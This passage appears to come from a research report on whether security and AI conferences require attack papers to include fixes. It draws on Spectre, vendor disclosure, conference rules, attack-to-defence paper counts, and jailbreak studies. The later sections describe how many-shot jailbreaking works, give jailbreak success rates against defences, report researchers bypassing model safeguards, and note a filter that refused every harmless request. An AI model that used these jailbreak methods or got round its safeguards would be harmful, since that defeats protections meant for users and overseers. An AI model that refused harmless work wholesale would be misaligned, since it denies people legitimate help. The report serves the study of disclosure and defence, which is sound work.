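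Spectre had partial mitigations. Programmers could insert instructions that stop the processor from guessing ahead (speculating) at risky points. Kocher and colleagues warned that inserting them everywhere would "severely degrade performance", while protecting only the sensitive routines would leave gaps. Old programs would also need recompiling, and the researchers had not tested the instructions on non-Intel chips. They also didn't know whether updates to the processors' built-in code (microcode) could help. Such an update might switch off speculation or stop speculative memory reads, but it would slow the processor significantly.

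"Spectre Attacks: Exploiting Speculative Execution" called any software or microcode countermeasure a stop-gap "pending further research". According to the paper, nobody could tell whether a given piece of code was safe on current processors, let alone future ones. A lasting solution would require chip designers and programmers to agree on what a processor may reveal, and would then require new processors that comply. The paper could not have met a requirement to provide a fix, though it would have met a request to discuss mitigations.

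*Automatic Detection of Speculative Execution Combinations* (2022) lists the Spectre paper as published at IEEE S&P in 2019. This is only moderate evidence that reviewers tolerate unfixed weaknesses, because Spectre was already famous by then and rejecting the paper would not have kept anything secret. The January 2018 release is better evidence that an unfixed flaw can become public, but the researchers released it themselves and needed no reviewer's approval. The same reference list includes several later papers on detecting or preventing Spectre leaks, so the attack did lead others to work on defences.

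CERT changed its official advice within days. VentureBeat (2018) reported on 4 January that, according to CERT, "Fully removing the vulnerability requires replacing vulnerable CPU hardware" and software patches would only mitigate it. Softpedia's *Security org provides awkward advice in CPU bug saga* noted that CERT then removed that recommendation and advised users to apply updates. The new advice was more practical because, as Schneier pointed out, there were no unaffected replacements to buy. But CERT had also explained in the first version that updates would not remove the flaw, and someone who saw only the later recommendation could easily have thought that updating solved the problem.

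### Variants since 2018

Kocher and colleagues had predicted that attackers could replace the parts of their method, because almost any observable effect of speculatively executed code might leak information. Others soon found variants, and in May 2018 CERT/CC published a notice on two of them, known as 3a and 4. That July, *Speculative Buffer Overflows* introduced Spectre1.1, which uses the same kind of wrong guess as the first Spectre variant. Its discoverers considered it minor, but it has its own CVE number.

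Newer hardware did not end the problem. A later group of flaws leaked data from other small buffers inside Intel processors. In its *Guidance for Vulnerabilities Affecting Modern Processors*, the US Department of Defense told readers to assume that every Intel x86 chip was affected, including those with built-in protection against Spectre and Meltdown. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich demonstrated a new attack, VMScape, that let a rented virtual machine read memory belonging to the software that hosted it.

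CVE coverage of these flaws is uneven. The first two Spectre variants each got one number covering all manufacturers, although a literal reading of the rules would probably have given each maker its own, since Intel, AMD and ARM design their processors separately. The shared weakness was still split by variant, and the list has gaps. Red Hat's *Micro-operations (μop/uop) cache attacks* describes another processor side channel with no known CVE number, and says that existing mitigations give some protection and that nobody had shown a practical danger.

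The CWE label doesn't fully restore the connection. CERT/CC's *CPU hardware utilizing speculative execution may be vulnerable to cache side-channel attacks* (2018) lists variants 3a and 4 under CWE-208, which covers information leaks through timing in general, a much wider category than speculative execution. The papers explain the common cause far better than either catalogue does.

### What got Spectre published

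Spectre's severity probably helped the paper get published. The flaw affected billions of devices and broke an assumption that much of computer security depends on, so it would have been hard to dismiss as a curiosity. Its severity also gave companies a reason to take part in coordinated disclosure. Kocher and colleagues thank Intel for communicating a clear timeline and connecting the researchers involved. After reading a draft, Intel's engineers said they would redefine an instruction discussed in the paper so that it reliably blocked speculation. Volkswagen, by contrast, heard about the Megamos paper late and went to court to stop its publication.

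The partial mitigations gave the vendors work to do during the embargo and a response to announce when it ended. Without these mitigations, the vendors might have pressed for a longer delay. It is hard to know how long Google would have agreed to wait, because the leak ended the embargo six days early.

Independent discovery may have mattered as much as any of this. Several teams had found the same flaw, so no company could have kept it quiet by persuading just one of them, and attackers might have found it too. The many programmers preparing patches made secrecy even harder.

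A less dramatic weakness might have been treated differently, though it could still have been published. Kocher and colleagues cite a 2016 preprint titled "Your processor leaks information - and there's nothing you can do about it". Evidently researchers could publish an unfixable processor weakness before Spectre, at least where no reviewer could block it. Spectre is a poor guide to how often unfixable weaknesses get published, because a case becomes well known only after somebody publishes it.

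### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about another kind of structural weakness. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a programming error won't remove them. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had reported their findings to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

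The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, so it reveals less than even the notice imagined for Megamos, which would have named the weak cipher without explaining how it worked. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

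The main difference from Spectre is that a replacement already exists. NIST, the American standards agency, has issued post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. They use different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI report that the new weaknesses don't affect them. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The standards are available partly by luck, since cryptographers developed them because of a different threat. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in July 2026 that because of this transition there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking cryptography (quoted in Willison, 2026).

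Details of a flaw are less useful to defenders when a replacement is ready. In 2018, people who wrote operating systems, browsers and compilers had to understand Spectre to devise mitigations for it. An organisation can adopt the new cryptographic standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, so publishing full details might mostly help attackers, at least until enough systems have switched.

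The companies withheld this weakness because so many systems still use the old algorithms, not because it lacked a fix. A replacement was ready, so by that measure it should have been easier to publish than Spectre. Anthropic's earlier work fits the same pattern. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. Requiring that users install a fix before publication would delay the disclosure of structural weaknesses far more than requiring only that a fix exist.

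Secrecy has drawbacks here too. Outside cryptographers can't check the findings or look for related weaknesses in other algorithms. The CVE rules would probably allow a number for a weakness of this kind, since cryptographic algorithms that have become insecure can count as vulnerabilities. But a CVE record has to point to public information about the specific flaw, and the companies haven't released any. They also haven't set a date for doing so, as CERT/CC or Project Zero would have done. Meanwhile, an organisation that can't replace all its cryptography at once can't tell from the statement which systems to move first.

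## What security conferences ask of attack papers

Computer security researchers publish much of their academic work at conferences, where reviewers choose which papers to accept. None of the four leading conferences (IEEE S&P, USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NDSS) has a written rule for 2026 requiring attack papers to include a working fix. Their rules cover the harm that research might cause and the duty to warn whoever can repair the system. Some reviewers may expect a defence anyway, but the evidence for that is anecdotal.

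### Two meanings of "mitigation"

USENIX Security has the most detailed rules of the four, and ACM CCS refers its authors to them. Under USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), reviewers judge papers on originality, relevance, correctness and clarity. Authors may submit attacks on AI models, including jailbreaks, adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong) and prompt injection (text that a model reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction). They must describe the attacker they have in mind and how general and practical the attack is, but they don't have to offer a defence.

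In the ethics rules, "mitigation" means reducing harms from the research itself, such as disrupting a live service during a test or giving criminals a new method. Every paper needs an appendix of up to a page in which the authors consider everyone the research might affect, explain why they went ahead with it and why they want to publish, and list the harms they have and have not mitigated. A researcher who tests on a private copy of the service, or holds back the attack code, has mitigated a harm even though the attacked system is as vulnerable as before.

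An author with no fix can therefore follow the rule by saying so. Because the appendix has a place for unsolved problems, authors have one less reason to present a point fix as a solution.

USENIX also uses "mitigation" in the ordinary sense of repairing a system, but that is mainly the job of the system's owner. Researchers should report a flaw as soon as they find it so that the owner can start early, since attackers may find it too. Authors who haven't reported it before submitting the paper must argue convincingly that waiting is better for users, or reviewers may reject the paper. Authors must also state whom they told and what happened as a result, though the owner need not have fixed anything.

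This duty is harder to carry out for a structural weakness than for a bug in one product, because a flaw in a training method that dozens of companies use has no single owner. USENIX suggests reporting widespread flaws through a coordinating body such as CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. All the companies would then hear about the flaw, though perhaps none could do much about it.

### Delay and discretion

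Authors must normally share their code and data when they submit a paper. USENIX lets them withhold attack code until defences are in place, if they explain why. That might take a few months for a patchable weakness, but it could take years for a structural one, during which other researchers can read about the attack but can't easily check it. Reviewers use the code when they judge a paper, so withholding it might also make the paper less likely to be accepted.

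Authors can also ask a conference to delay publishing their paper. USENIX Security accepted papers for 2026 in two rounds, and first-round authors had to finish their papers by 15 January but could request an embargo until the conference opened on 12 August. Almost seven months is enough time for most patches but not for most redesigns. When the embargo ends, the paper is published whether or not anyone has fixed the flaw.

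Reviewers have some discretion to keep an unfixed attack out. USENIX tells them to acknowledge that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice, and a reviewer who considered an unfixed attack too dangerous could cite that guidance. A 2026 rule change may also lead to rejections, because reviewers can now request only changes that take up to two weeks, not major revisions. In that time, an author can write a paragraph about possible defences but can rarely build and test them. A reviewer who thinks a tested defence is essential would therefore have to recommend rejection. It is unclear how often reviewers recommend rejection for either reason.

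For 2027, USENIX recommends an ethics appendix but no longer requires one.

The conference rewards defences separately, through its Internet Defense Prize. Meta has funded the prize since 2014, and it goes to researchers with a working prototype, particularly in prevention and defence. A prize like this is one way to answer Zhang's call for better incentives without making attack papers harder to publish.

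### A venue for attacks

USENIX also runs WOOT, which began in 2007 as the Workshop on Offensive Technologies. In the first call for papers, USENIX offered a forum for "tools and techniques for attack" and argued that progress in security depends on understanding both attack and defence. The organisers invited work on finding flaws, building malware and breaking real cryptography. The call included no rules on ethics, disclosure or defences.

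WOOT's organisers said they founded it because they wanted practical work as well as the kind of paper that traditional venues published. They did not give other venues' rejection of attacks without fixes as the reason. They encouraged people to write up talks from hacker conferences such as Black Hat.

WOOT, now a full conference, still invites new attacks. USENIX's *WOOT '26 Call for Papers* also invites work on the limits of published defences and ways around mitigations, so a researcher who finds that a fix was only a point fix can submit that result. Authors who report vulnerabilities must now discuss what they have done, or plan to do, to address them. This applies to hardware design weaknesses as well as software bugs. The call gives telling the vendor as an example, so WOOT's rule is relatively mild among fix requirements.

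Security conferences' rules about subject matter could affect papers on structural AI weaknesses more than their other requirements do. WOOT is likely to reject papers whose main contribution is to machine learning or AI, and USENIX Security rejects machine-learning papers that aren't relevant to the wider field of systems security. A practical attack on an AI product would suit either venue, but a paper on why a training method leaves models open to attack might not, and would probably go to a machine-learning conference instead. A count of papers at security conferences could therefore understate structural weaknesses even if no reviewer had ever asked for a fix.

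### Rules at six conferences

Happe and Cito's *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2026) compares the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences. The table shows four of the seven items they checked. "Conditional" means the conference encourages the item or requires it only in some cases.

| Conference | Separate ethics section | Weighing of benefits and harms | Mitigations | Disclosure to vendors |
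|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| IEEE EuroS&P | No rule | Required | No rule | No rule |
| ACM AsiaCCS | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

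The other three items are an analysis of who might be affected, a discussion of misuse, and approval from an ethics board. None of the seven items requires a fix for the attacked system. Authors can satisfy the item on mitigations by advising defenders, but also by protecting the laboratory or restricting access to the code. All six conferences reserve the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. Two of them, EuroS&P and AsiaCCS, give authors only a sentence or two of vague guidance, which leaves more to the individual reviewer's judgment.

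### What published papers contain

Happe and Cito also examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present AI agents capable of breaking into computer systems. Of these, 31 (57%) acknowledged that other people could misuse the work. Only 8 of the 54 (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the tool or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Counting general security advice raises the share to a third. Precautions to keep the agent from doing damage during the experiment were more common, and 91% of the papers described them.

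These authors built attack tools, and most were not studying weaknesses in AI. An author whose agent exploits well-known flaws has no new flaw to fix. Only one of the 54 papers reported a previously unknown vulnerability, and its authors disclosed it. The 15% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often papers about AI weaknesses lack a fix.

In nine papers (17%), researchers bypassed a model's safeguards so that it would carry out the attack, and none of them mentioned telling the model's provider. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see these bypasses as a normal by-product of the work. Each bypass is in effect a jailbreak, but the papers describe it as a step in a method rather than a finding, so a count of only papers about jailbreaks would miss all nine.

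The audit also provides weak evidence that reviewers were not insisting on mitigations. Thirty-five of the papers came from a database of published work and the other 19 were preprints. The published papers were no better on most measures, and none of the differences was statistically significant. If reviewers had insisted on mitigations, the published papers should have contained more of them. But many of these papers appeared at smaller venues, and most predate the 2026 rules.

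Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will change much, because authors can comply by documenting harms without preventing any. They want conferences to ask what concrete steps authors have taken to prevent misuse, and what harm remains. An author reporting a weakness that can't be fixed could still answer both questions honestly.

In *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences in 2024. They found that 257 papers, or 22%, mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities, and that 839 did not discuss ethics. Most of those 839 covered theory, system designs or detection methods and reported no specific vulnerability, and the conferences did not yet require a discussion of ethics.

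The 22% is not a compliance rate, because the researchers didn't count how many papers had a vulnerability to disclose. They also didn't record how many of the disclosed flaws had a fix by the time of publication, which would be much more useful for understanding a fix requirement. If nearly all of them did, reviewers or the authors themselves might be holding back flaws without a fix.

Sri Ramulu and colleagues point out that their data exclude unpublished research, though their interviews with 24 security researchers provide a little evidence about it. Several had dropped ideas on ethical grounds. One had wanted to reproduce sophisticated cyberattacks but couldn't see how to do it responsibly on a university network. They cited the harm of doing the research, not the lack of a fix. Another interviewee described working on a fix with a system's maintainers as soon as the team realised a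 vulnerability was real. Some researchers evidently try to supply fixes because they think it is right, which could affect what they publish even without pressure from reviewers.

### What reviewers expect

Soneji and colleagues interviewed 21 committee members, who would probably have mentioned an informal requirement for defences if there were one. None named a missing defence as a reason to reject a paper, or a defence as a criterion for judging one. Nineteen looked for novelty and nine for correctness. One thought that the top four conferences favoured attack papers over defence papers, and proposed a separate conference for attacks with professional hackers among the reviewers.

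However, the questions were open-ended, so a reviewer could hold such an expectation without mentioning it. The interviews also took place in 2019 and early 2020, before most of today's research on attacking language models.

On Computer Architecture Today, Sethumadhavan and Tang described a distaste for attack papers, but this is even weaker evidence because their sample was tiny. More than one respected researcher had asked them whether finding a bug was really computer science or engineering, which is not a complaint about missing fixes. A reviewer who thinks this way wants a general lesson, and so should object more to a paper about a single coding error than to one about a flawed design. This prejudice might even favour papers about structural weaknesses.

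Sethumadhavan and Tang also list what makes a good attack paper, including a new class of vulnerability, an attack that needs little access, and a large impact. They want authors to give vendors time to respond, but they don't ask for a defence. Two of their examples are design-level attacks that top security conferences published without a finished fix. In a 2016 IEEE S&P paper, researchers showed how to build a hidden backdoor into a chip. Sethumadhavan and Tang describe that paper as a call to look for solutions. Their own CLKscrew attack, presented at USENIX Security in 2017, misused the controls that set a chip's voltage and speed. They had told the vendors beforehand, but the vendors were still working on mitigations when the two wrote their post. These examples show that reviewers sometimes accept papers on unfixed design weaknesses, but not how many such papers they reject.

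In its 2023 guidelines, NeurIPS told reviewers to expect defences with some new attacks and described this as standard in computer security. The 2026 rules of the six conferences don't include this expectation, and the 21 committee members didn't mention it. NeurIPS may have had an unwritten habit in mind, or confused the duty to warn a vendor with a duty to supply a defence. If reviewers followed the guidelines, a paper on an unfixable AI weakness could have faced a stricter test at a machine-learning conference than at a security one, though NeurIPS's current handbook is milder.

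Reviewers' demands could also conflict. In a later post on Computer Architecture Today, Sethumadhavan describes an imaginary harsh reviewer who believes that defences should respond only to known or popular attacks. If another reviewer rejects attacks that have no defence, neither kind of paper can be published first. Sethumadhavan had served on nearly twenty programme committees and saw only occasional traces of the harsh reviewer's attitude, so a complete deadlock is probably rare.

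### Should authors have to supply a fix?

Conferences have good reasons to ask for a defence. A published attack is less dangerous if readers also learn how to stop it, and people who run the affected systems can use the defence straight away. Building a defence also tests the authors' explanation of the attack. If they think the attack depends on one feature of a model, but it still works after they remove that feature, they have misunderstood the cause.

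This last benefit doesn't depend on finding a defence that works. A paper reporting that three sensible defences failed gives readers some evidence that the weakness is structural. Requiring authors to look for a defence and report the results would keep much of the benefit without excluding unfixable weaknesses. Testing defences would still take time, and a few weak attempts could make a problem look harder to fix than it is.

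Many researchers who find AI weaknesses can't test a real fix. Someone outside the company that owns a commercial model usually can't retrain it or see how its safeguards work. They can put a filter in front of the model and show that it blocks their own attack, but the filter is likely to stop only that attack. Requiring a tested defence would favour the company's own staff, who have access to the model but may need permission to publish.

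Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, object for a different reason: AI researchers have borrowed too many of their ideas about publication from computer security. They argue that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Publication helps defenders less where these conditions don't hold, as with nuclear engineering or Blaze's master-key attack. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that carries a risk of misuse will make people less secure in a significant fraction of cases.

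Most of their argument is about people misusing AI, not about flaws in AI models. In one of their examples, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The weakness there is people's trust in a familiar voice, which no software update will change. But the authors also ask whether a weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system" or whether a superficial change could remove it. That is close to the distinction between structural and patchable weaknesses, and it applies to models too.

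Their framework gives mixed results when applied to models. They count the ability to impose a solution centrally as a reason to publish. A company that runs its own model can change it for every user at once, whereas people who have downloaded a model can keep using the old version. But central control is little help if nobody knows what change would fix the weakness.

Shevlane and Dafoe treat the lack of a solution as a reason for caution about publishing. If every researcher withheld unfixed weaknesses, most published weaknesses would be patchable, as they would be under a strict fix requirement. For technology that is itself defective, such as a text generator prone to profanity, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers could solve the problem before publishing, which might delay publication indefinitely if the weakness is structural.

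Much depends on whether defenders can use knowledge of a weakness that has no fix. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that warning the public about fake text helps much, because people would have to become suspicious of everything they read. Organisations that use AI models often have better options. A hospital that learns of an unfixable weakness can decide not to give the model access to patient records. This removes that particular risk to patients, but only if the hospital learns of the weakness before it connects the model to the records.

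Researchers can also release a basic result without the detailed method, code or ready-made tools, or share some of these only with other scientists, as Shevlane and Dafoe note. USENIX's rule on withholding attack code is similar. If a model has an unfixed weakness, the basic result may be all the hospital needs, while an unskilled attacker would get far more use out of the code.

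## Jailbreak and other attack papers: what the counts show

Attack papers are common in AI security. Zhang counted 644 of them and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper. If reviewers routinely rejected attacks that came without a fix, attack papers should be fairly scarce, so a strict fix requirement across the whole field is unlikely. The count is much weaker evidence against milder requirements, because an attack paper can also contain a defence.

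### Attacks and defences by venue

The count draws on 16 systematisation of knowledge (SoK) papers, the security field's term for reviews that organise and assess earlier research on a topic. Zhang labelled each work in their bibliographies as an attack, a defence or "other", mostly from its title and the review's description of it. Zhang counted each work once, even if several reviews cited it.

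Security venues publish far more attack papers relative to defence papers than AI venues do. Zhang found 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers from security venues (2.10 to 1), and 332 and 297 from AI venues (1.12 to 1). The remaining 123 attack papers and 131 defence papers were preprints or came from other venues. The ratio varies more widely between individual conferences.

| Conference | Field | Attack papers per defence paper |
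|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | Security | 3.00 |
| NDSS | Security | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | Security | 1.95 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 0.95 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.82 |
| AAAI | AI | 0.71 |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.64 |
| ICCV | Computer vision | 10.00 |
| ECCV | Computer vision | 17.00 |

The highest ratios probably rest on very few defence papers. A ratio of exactly 17 could mean 17 attacks and a single defence.

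At the four leading security conferences, attack papers outnumber defence papers by two or three to one. This is hard to reconcile with NeurIPS's 2023 remark that the computer security field expects new attacks to come with defences. NeurIPS has more defence papers than attack papers, but this may not result from a requirement to include fixes, because ICML and AAAI do too and most of the papers Zhang counted probably predate the 2023 guidelines.

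An earlier study, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), supports the figures for security conferences. It examined all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine-learning systems that the same four conferences published from 2019 to 2021, and classed 64 as attacks and 24 as defences, a ratio of 2.7 to 1. Six of the 64 mainly proposed a detection system and then tried to fool it. Excluding those six lowers the ratio to 2.4 to 1. Because the study drew on the conferences' full proceedings, its result doesn't depend on which papers a review author chose to cite.

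### How firm the overall ratio is

Zhang's overall figure depends on that choice, and two of the 16 reviews influence it especially strongly. One covers black-box attacks, which work without access to a model's internals, and cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. The other covers certified robustness, a family of defences with a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input won't alter the model's answer. It cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. The table shows how the total changes when either review is left out. Except in the first row, a paper counts once for every review that cites it.

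| Reviews included | Attacks | Defences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16, duplicates removed | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| All 16, duplicates kept | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the review of black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the review of certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

Attacks lead in every row and in 12 of the 16 individual reviews (Zhang's text gives 11, but the appendix lists 12). The size of the lead is much less certain, because removing a single review can nearly eliminate it or more than double it.

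Removing duplicates cut the attack total by 18% and the defence total by 8%, so review authors are more likely to cite the same attack papers than the same defence papers. This fits Zhang's view that a well-known attack keeps its standing for years while a defence soon looks provisional.

Zhang points out that the most attack-heavy reviews are each about a particular kind of attack, and the defence-heavy ones are mostly about a particular kind of protection. So the ratio partly reflects which topics people had recently chosen to review.

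Zhang also looked at 21 other surveys and reports an average of 2.15 attacks per defence across the 15 that had a ratio. Averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance. Suppose one survey cites 50 attacks and 10 defences, and another cites 10 attacks and 50 defences. Together they cite 60 of each, but their ratios are 5 and 0.2, which average 2.6. Adding up the papers in the 15 surveys instead gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, or 1.68 attacks per defence. Zhang's appendix also lists a survey of machine unlearning (making a trained model forget some of its data) with 14 attacks and 68 defences but no ratio. Including it lowers the figure to 1.45.

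### Why attacks are easier to publish

Part of Zhang's explanation is that reviewers test defences more harshly. Zhang also thinks it is easier for an attack to count as new. Every new model or product gives researchers another target, and using a known technique on it successfully can be enough for a paper. After OpenAI released its GPT models, for example, researchers rushed to publish membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. A review that Zhang cites found that many of those papers relied on weak or flawed tests.

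Attacks are also more interesting to read about than defences, because showing that a trusted system fails is a clear and surprising result. Gradual hardening is dull by comparison and may look foolish if somebody breaks it later. Defences can also interfere with one another, so protecting a model against altered inputs might make it leak more private data. Companies have reasons to keep their own protections secret, which makes defences look rarer in the literature than they are in practice.

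The reason most relevant to fix requirements is that defences can cost more than attacks. An academic team can often demonstrate an attack with ordinary equipment, while a defence may require changes to a production system or to the hardware. Zhang's example is the theft of neural networks through physical side channels, such as the electromagnetic signals from the chip that runs the model. Protecting against this may require redesigning the hardware, yet the review cites 70 attack papers and 16 defence papers. Researchers have evidently been able to publish many papers on a weakness that looks at least partly structural. Some of the attack papers may have included partial defences, such as added noise, and nobody knows how many others reviewers rejected. Still, a strict fix requirement would have made it hard to publish 70 attack papers.

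Zhang considers the objection that researchers in a young field must find weaknesses before they can fix them. If so, the gap should narrow as the field matures. In Zhang's sample, the gap opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021. It seems to shrink after that, but Zhang attributes this to the delay before reviews cover recent work.

### Attack papers with a defence inside

Zhang classified mixed papers by whichever side dominated, so a paper with eleven pages of attack and one page of defence counted as an attack paper. A conference could therefore require a defence with every attack and still publish many papers that Zhang would count as attacks. Zhang put papers in which neither side dominated into "other" and left them out of the count, though these were the papers that complied most fully with a fix requirement.

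If just 126 of the 644 papers Zhang labelled attacks, about one in five, also tested a defence, the number of papers containing a defence would also be 644. Zhang didn't record how many attack papers tested a defence.

Apruzzese and colleagues write that most of the attack papers they read from security conferences "also discuss some countermeasures", but they don't give a number or distinguish a tested defence from a paragraph of advice. This pattern could come from reviewers enforcing the mildest kind of fix requirement, or from authors wanting their work to be useful.

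Neither study classified the attacks as patchable or structural, and a skew can't be detected without that classification. In the invented example with 100 weaknesses, 50 attack papers appear if venues treat all findings equally, 26 if they never publish a finding without a fix, and 35 if point fixes pass as real ones. Someone who only counts attack papers can't tell which case applies, because they don't know how many papers would have appeared if venues treated all findings equally.

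A better study would sample attack papers and record whether each one tests a mitigation, whether the mitigation stops attacks other than the paper's own, and whether the underlying flaw could be patched. Ideally, it would include rejected papers, which conferences rarely release.

### Jailbreak papers

Surveys of language models also cite more attack papers than defence papers overall, though the ratio again depends on what is under review. Four surveys in Zhang's set cover attacks on language models, mainly jailbreaks, and ways to protect against them. Together they cite 156 attack papers and 86 defence papers (1.81 to 1), with some papers probably counted more than once. The ratios for individual surveys range from 0.81 to 5.13. A separate review of jailbreak guardrails, the filters and checks that companies place around a model, cites 35 attacks and 58 defences.

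The newest count comes from *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which covers work available up to August 2026. The initial search found 271 candidate attacks and 88 candidate defences, a ratio of more than three to one. Removing duplicates and irrelevant work left 116 attacks and 63 defences, again about 1.8 to 1. This screening removed more than half of the attacks but under a third of the defences, so a raw search can make the field look more lopsided than it is.

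Nobody appears to have published a count of how many jailbreak papers test a defence. Mia and colleagues say that researchers have done little to test attacks on a model's planning and reasoning against defences. Such testing is slightly different from offering a fix, because researchers who run a new jailbreak against existing defences are usually trying to show how strong the attack is, and may have no protection to offer when it succeeds.

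Even testing a defence may reveal little about the underlying weakness. Mia and colleagues tried nine published jailbreaks on an AI agent, using 50 harmful requests for each, then repeated the tests with each of 16 defences. With no defence added, the jailbreaks succeeded 34% of the time on average. One defence, which shows the model examples of how to refuse, cut the success rates of three jailbreaks to zero. But it only lowered the rate for the strongest jailbreak, AutoDAN, from 76% to 66%, and for another, CodeChameleon, from 62% to 46%.

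Another defence, Prompt Guard, stopped all nine jailbreaks, but in a separate test it also refused all 250 harmless requests, so it would have made the agent useless. To judge a defence, a reviewer has to ask what else it stops and what drawbacks it has, and few attack researchers could answer that without doing a second project. These tests used small open models, and the figures might be quite different for large commercial ones, but it would still be difficult to judge a defence from one attack.

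### Telling the vendor

Requirements to notify a vendor or wait for a patch can affect which findings get published only if researchers contact vendors. For *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), Lent, Galinkin and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published between 2019 and 2024. None stated that its authors had disclosed a weakness to a vendor. Forty-one of the 80 (51%) did not discuss ethics, and 37% mentioned that someone might misuse the work.

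Some of the 80 papers proposed defences and had nothing to disclose. Many of the others attacked models the researchers had trained themselves, or free models such as BERT and RoBERTa that were no longer state of the art. An author may also have written to a company without mentioning it in the paper. However, the papers that tested newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, did not mention disclosure either. Lent and colleagues searched for terms such as "adversarial" and "backdoor" but not "jailbreak", so their result applies to jailbreak papers only indirectly. Happe and Cito likewise found that papers on AI hacking agents did not mention disclosing bypassed safeguards.

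So vendors probably didn't hold back much of this literature by asking for time to prepare a patch. Authors could still have avoided topics they thought would cause trouble, and the survey would not have detected that.

Lent and colleagues think disclosure is poorly suited to language models, partly because many of the models' flaws are structural. They explain that a weakness may be endemic to a model or need prohibitively expensive retraining to remove. Their example is LAION-5B, a public collection of images and captions that turned out to contain child sexual abuse material. LAION took the dataset offline, but that didn't fix models already trained on it, so the companies behind those models had to choose between retraining and accepting the risk. Lent and colleagues still consider disclosure worthwhile in such cases, because people who know about a risk can decide how to handle it.

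There are also practical obstacles to reporting weaknesses. A free model may no longer have a maintainer. Language researchers like to test a method on as many models as possible, and a paper that covers twenty could require writing to a dozen organisations, each with its own procedure.

Lent and colleagues advise researchers to contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication where they can, and to make a reasonable effort to do so when the model is free and has no obvious owner. They also want researchers to provide "viable defenses for the most vulnerable scenarios". This is a kind of fix requirement, and it would be hardest to meet for the endemic weaknesses the paper describes.

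Their count could also miss defences, because they classified each paper from its title and abstract. A paper that presented only an attack there counted as an attack even if it offered a defence later on.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

The well-documented release of Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) went very differently from those of the papers in that survey. The paper describes an attack that fills one long prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then ends the prompt with the attacker's real question. A handful of these conversations had little effect, but as the researchers added more, up to 256, Anthropic's Claude 2.0 became increasingly likely to comply. The attack also worked on other companies' models.

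The weakness looks structural because it seems to come from in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. This ability is part of what makes language models useful. Anthropic's researchers found that the attack became more effective with more examples, following the same kind of curve as performance on harmless tasks. It often needed fewer examples on larger models, which tend to be better at in-context learning. Limiting prompt length would have stopped the attack completely, but customers wanted long prompts.

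The researchers also tried training the model to refuse such prompts, but the attack succeeded again once the prompt contained enough examples. Screening and altering prompts before the model read them worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Anthropic put some mitigations in place before publishing, and said it was still working on others and watching for variations of the attack that might evade them.

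Anthropic had also briefed other AI developers, including competitors, in advance. It said it went public without a complete fix because it hoped more researchers would look for one and expected others to discover such a simple attack soon anyway. It also judged that models in 2024 were not yet dangerous enough for a jailbreak to be catastrophic, so it was better to deal with the problem then than later.

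At least one other team took up the problem a year later. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reported that extra training and cleaning up the input each helped a little. Using both made the attack much less effective but did not remove the vulnerability, and the model could still learn from harmless examples and hold ordinary conversations.

This case is good evidence that a company can publish and accurately describe a structural weakness in its own product before anyone has a full fix. It is weaker evidence about outsiders, because Anthropic could test mitigations inside its own systems and decide for itself when they were good enough. Anthropic also had partial fixes to announce when it published, as the chipmakers did with Spectre, and it might have waited longer if every mitigation had failed.

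The research paper, *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024), later appeared at NeurIPS. Its abstract describes the attack, the models it worked on and the power law it follows, but mentions no mitigation. Lent and colleagues' method would have classed the paper as an attack, and Zhang might well have done the same.

### Known weaknesses and new jailbreaks

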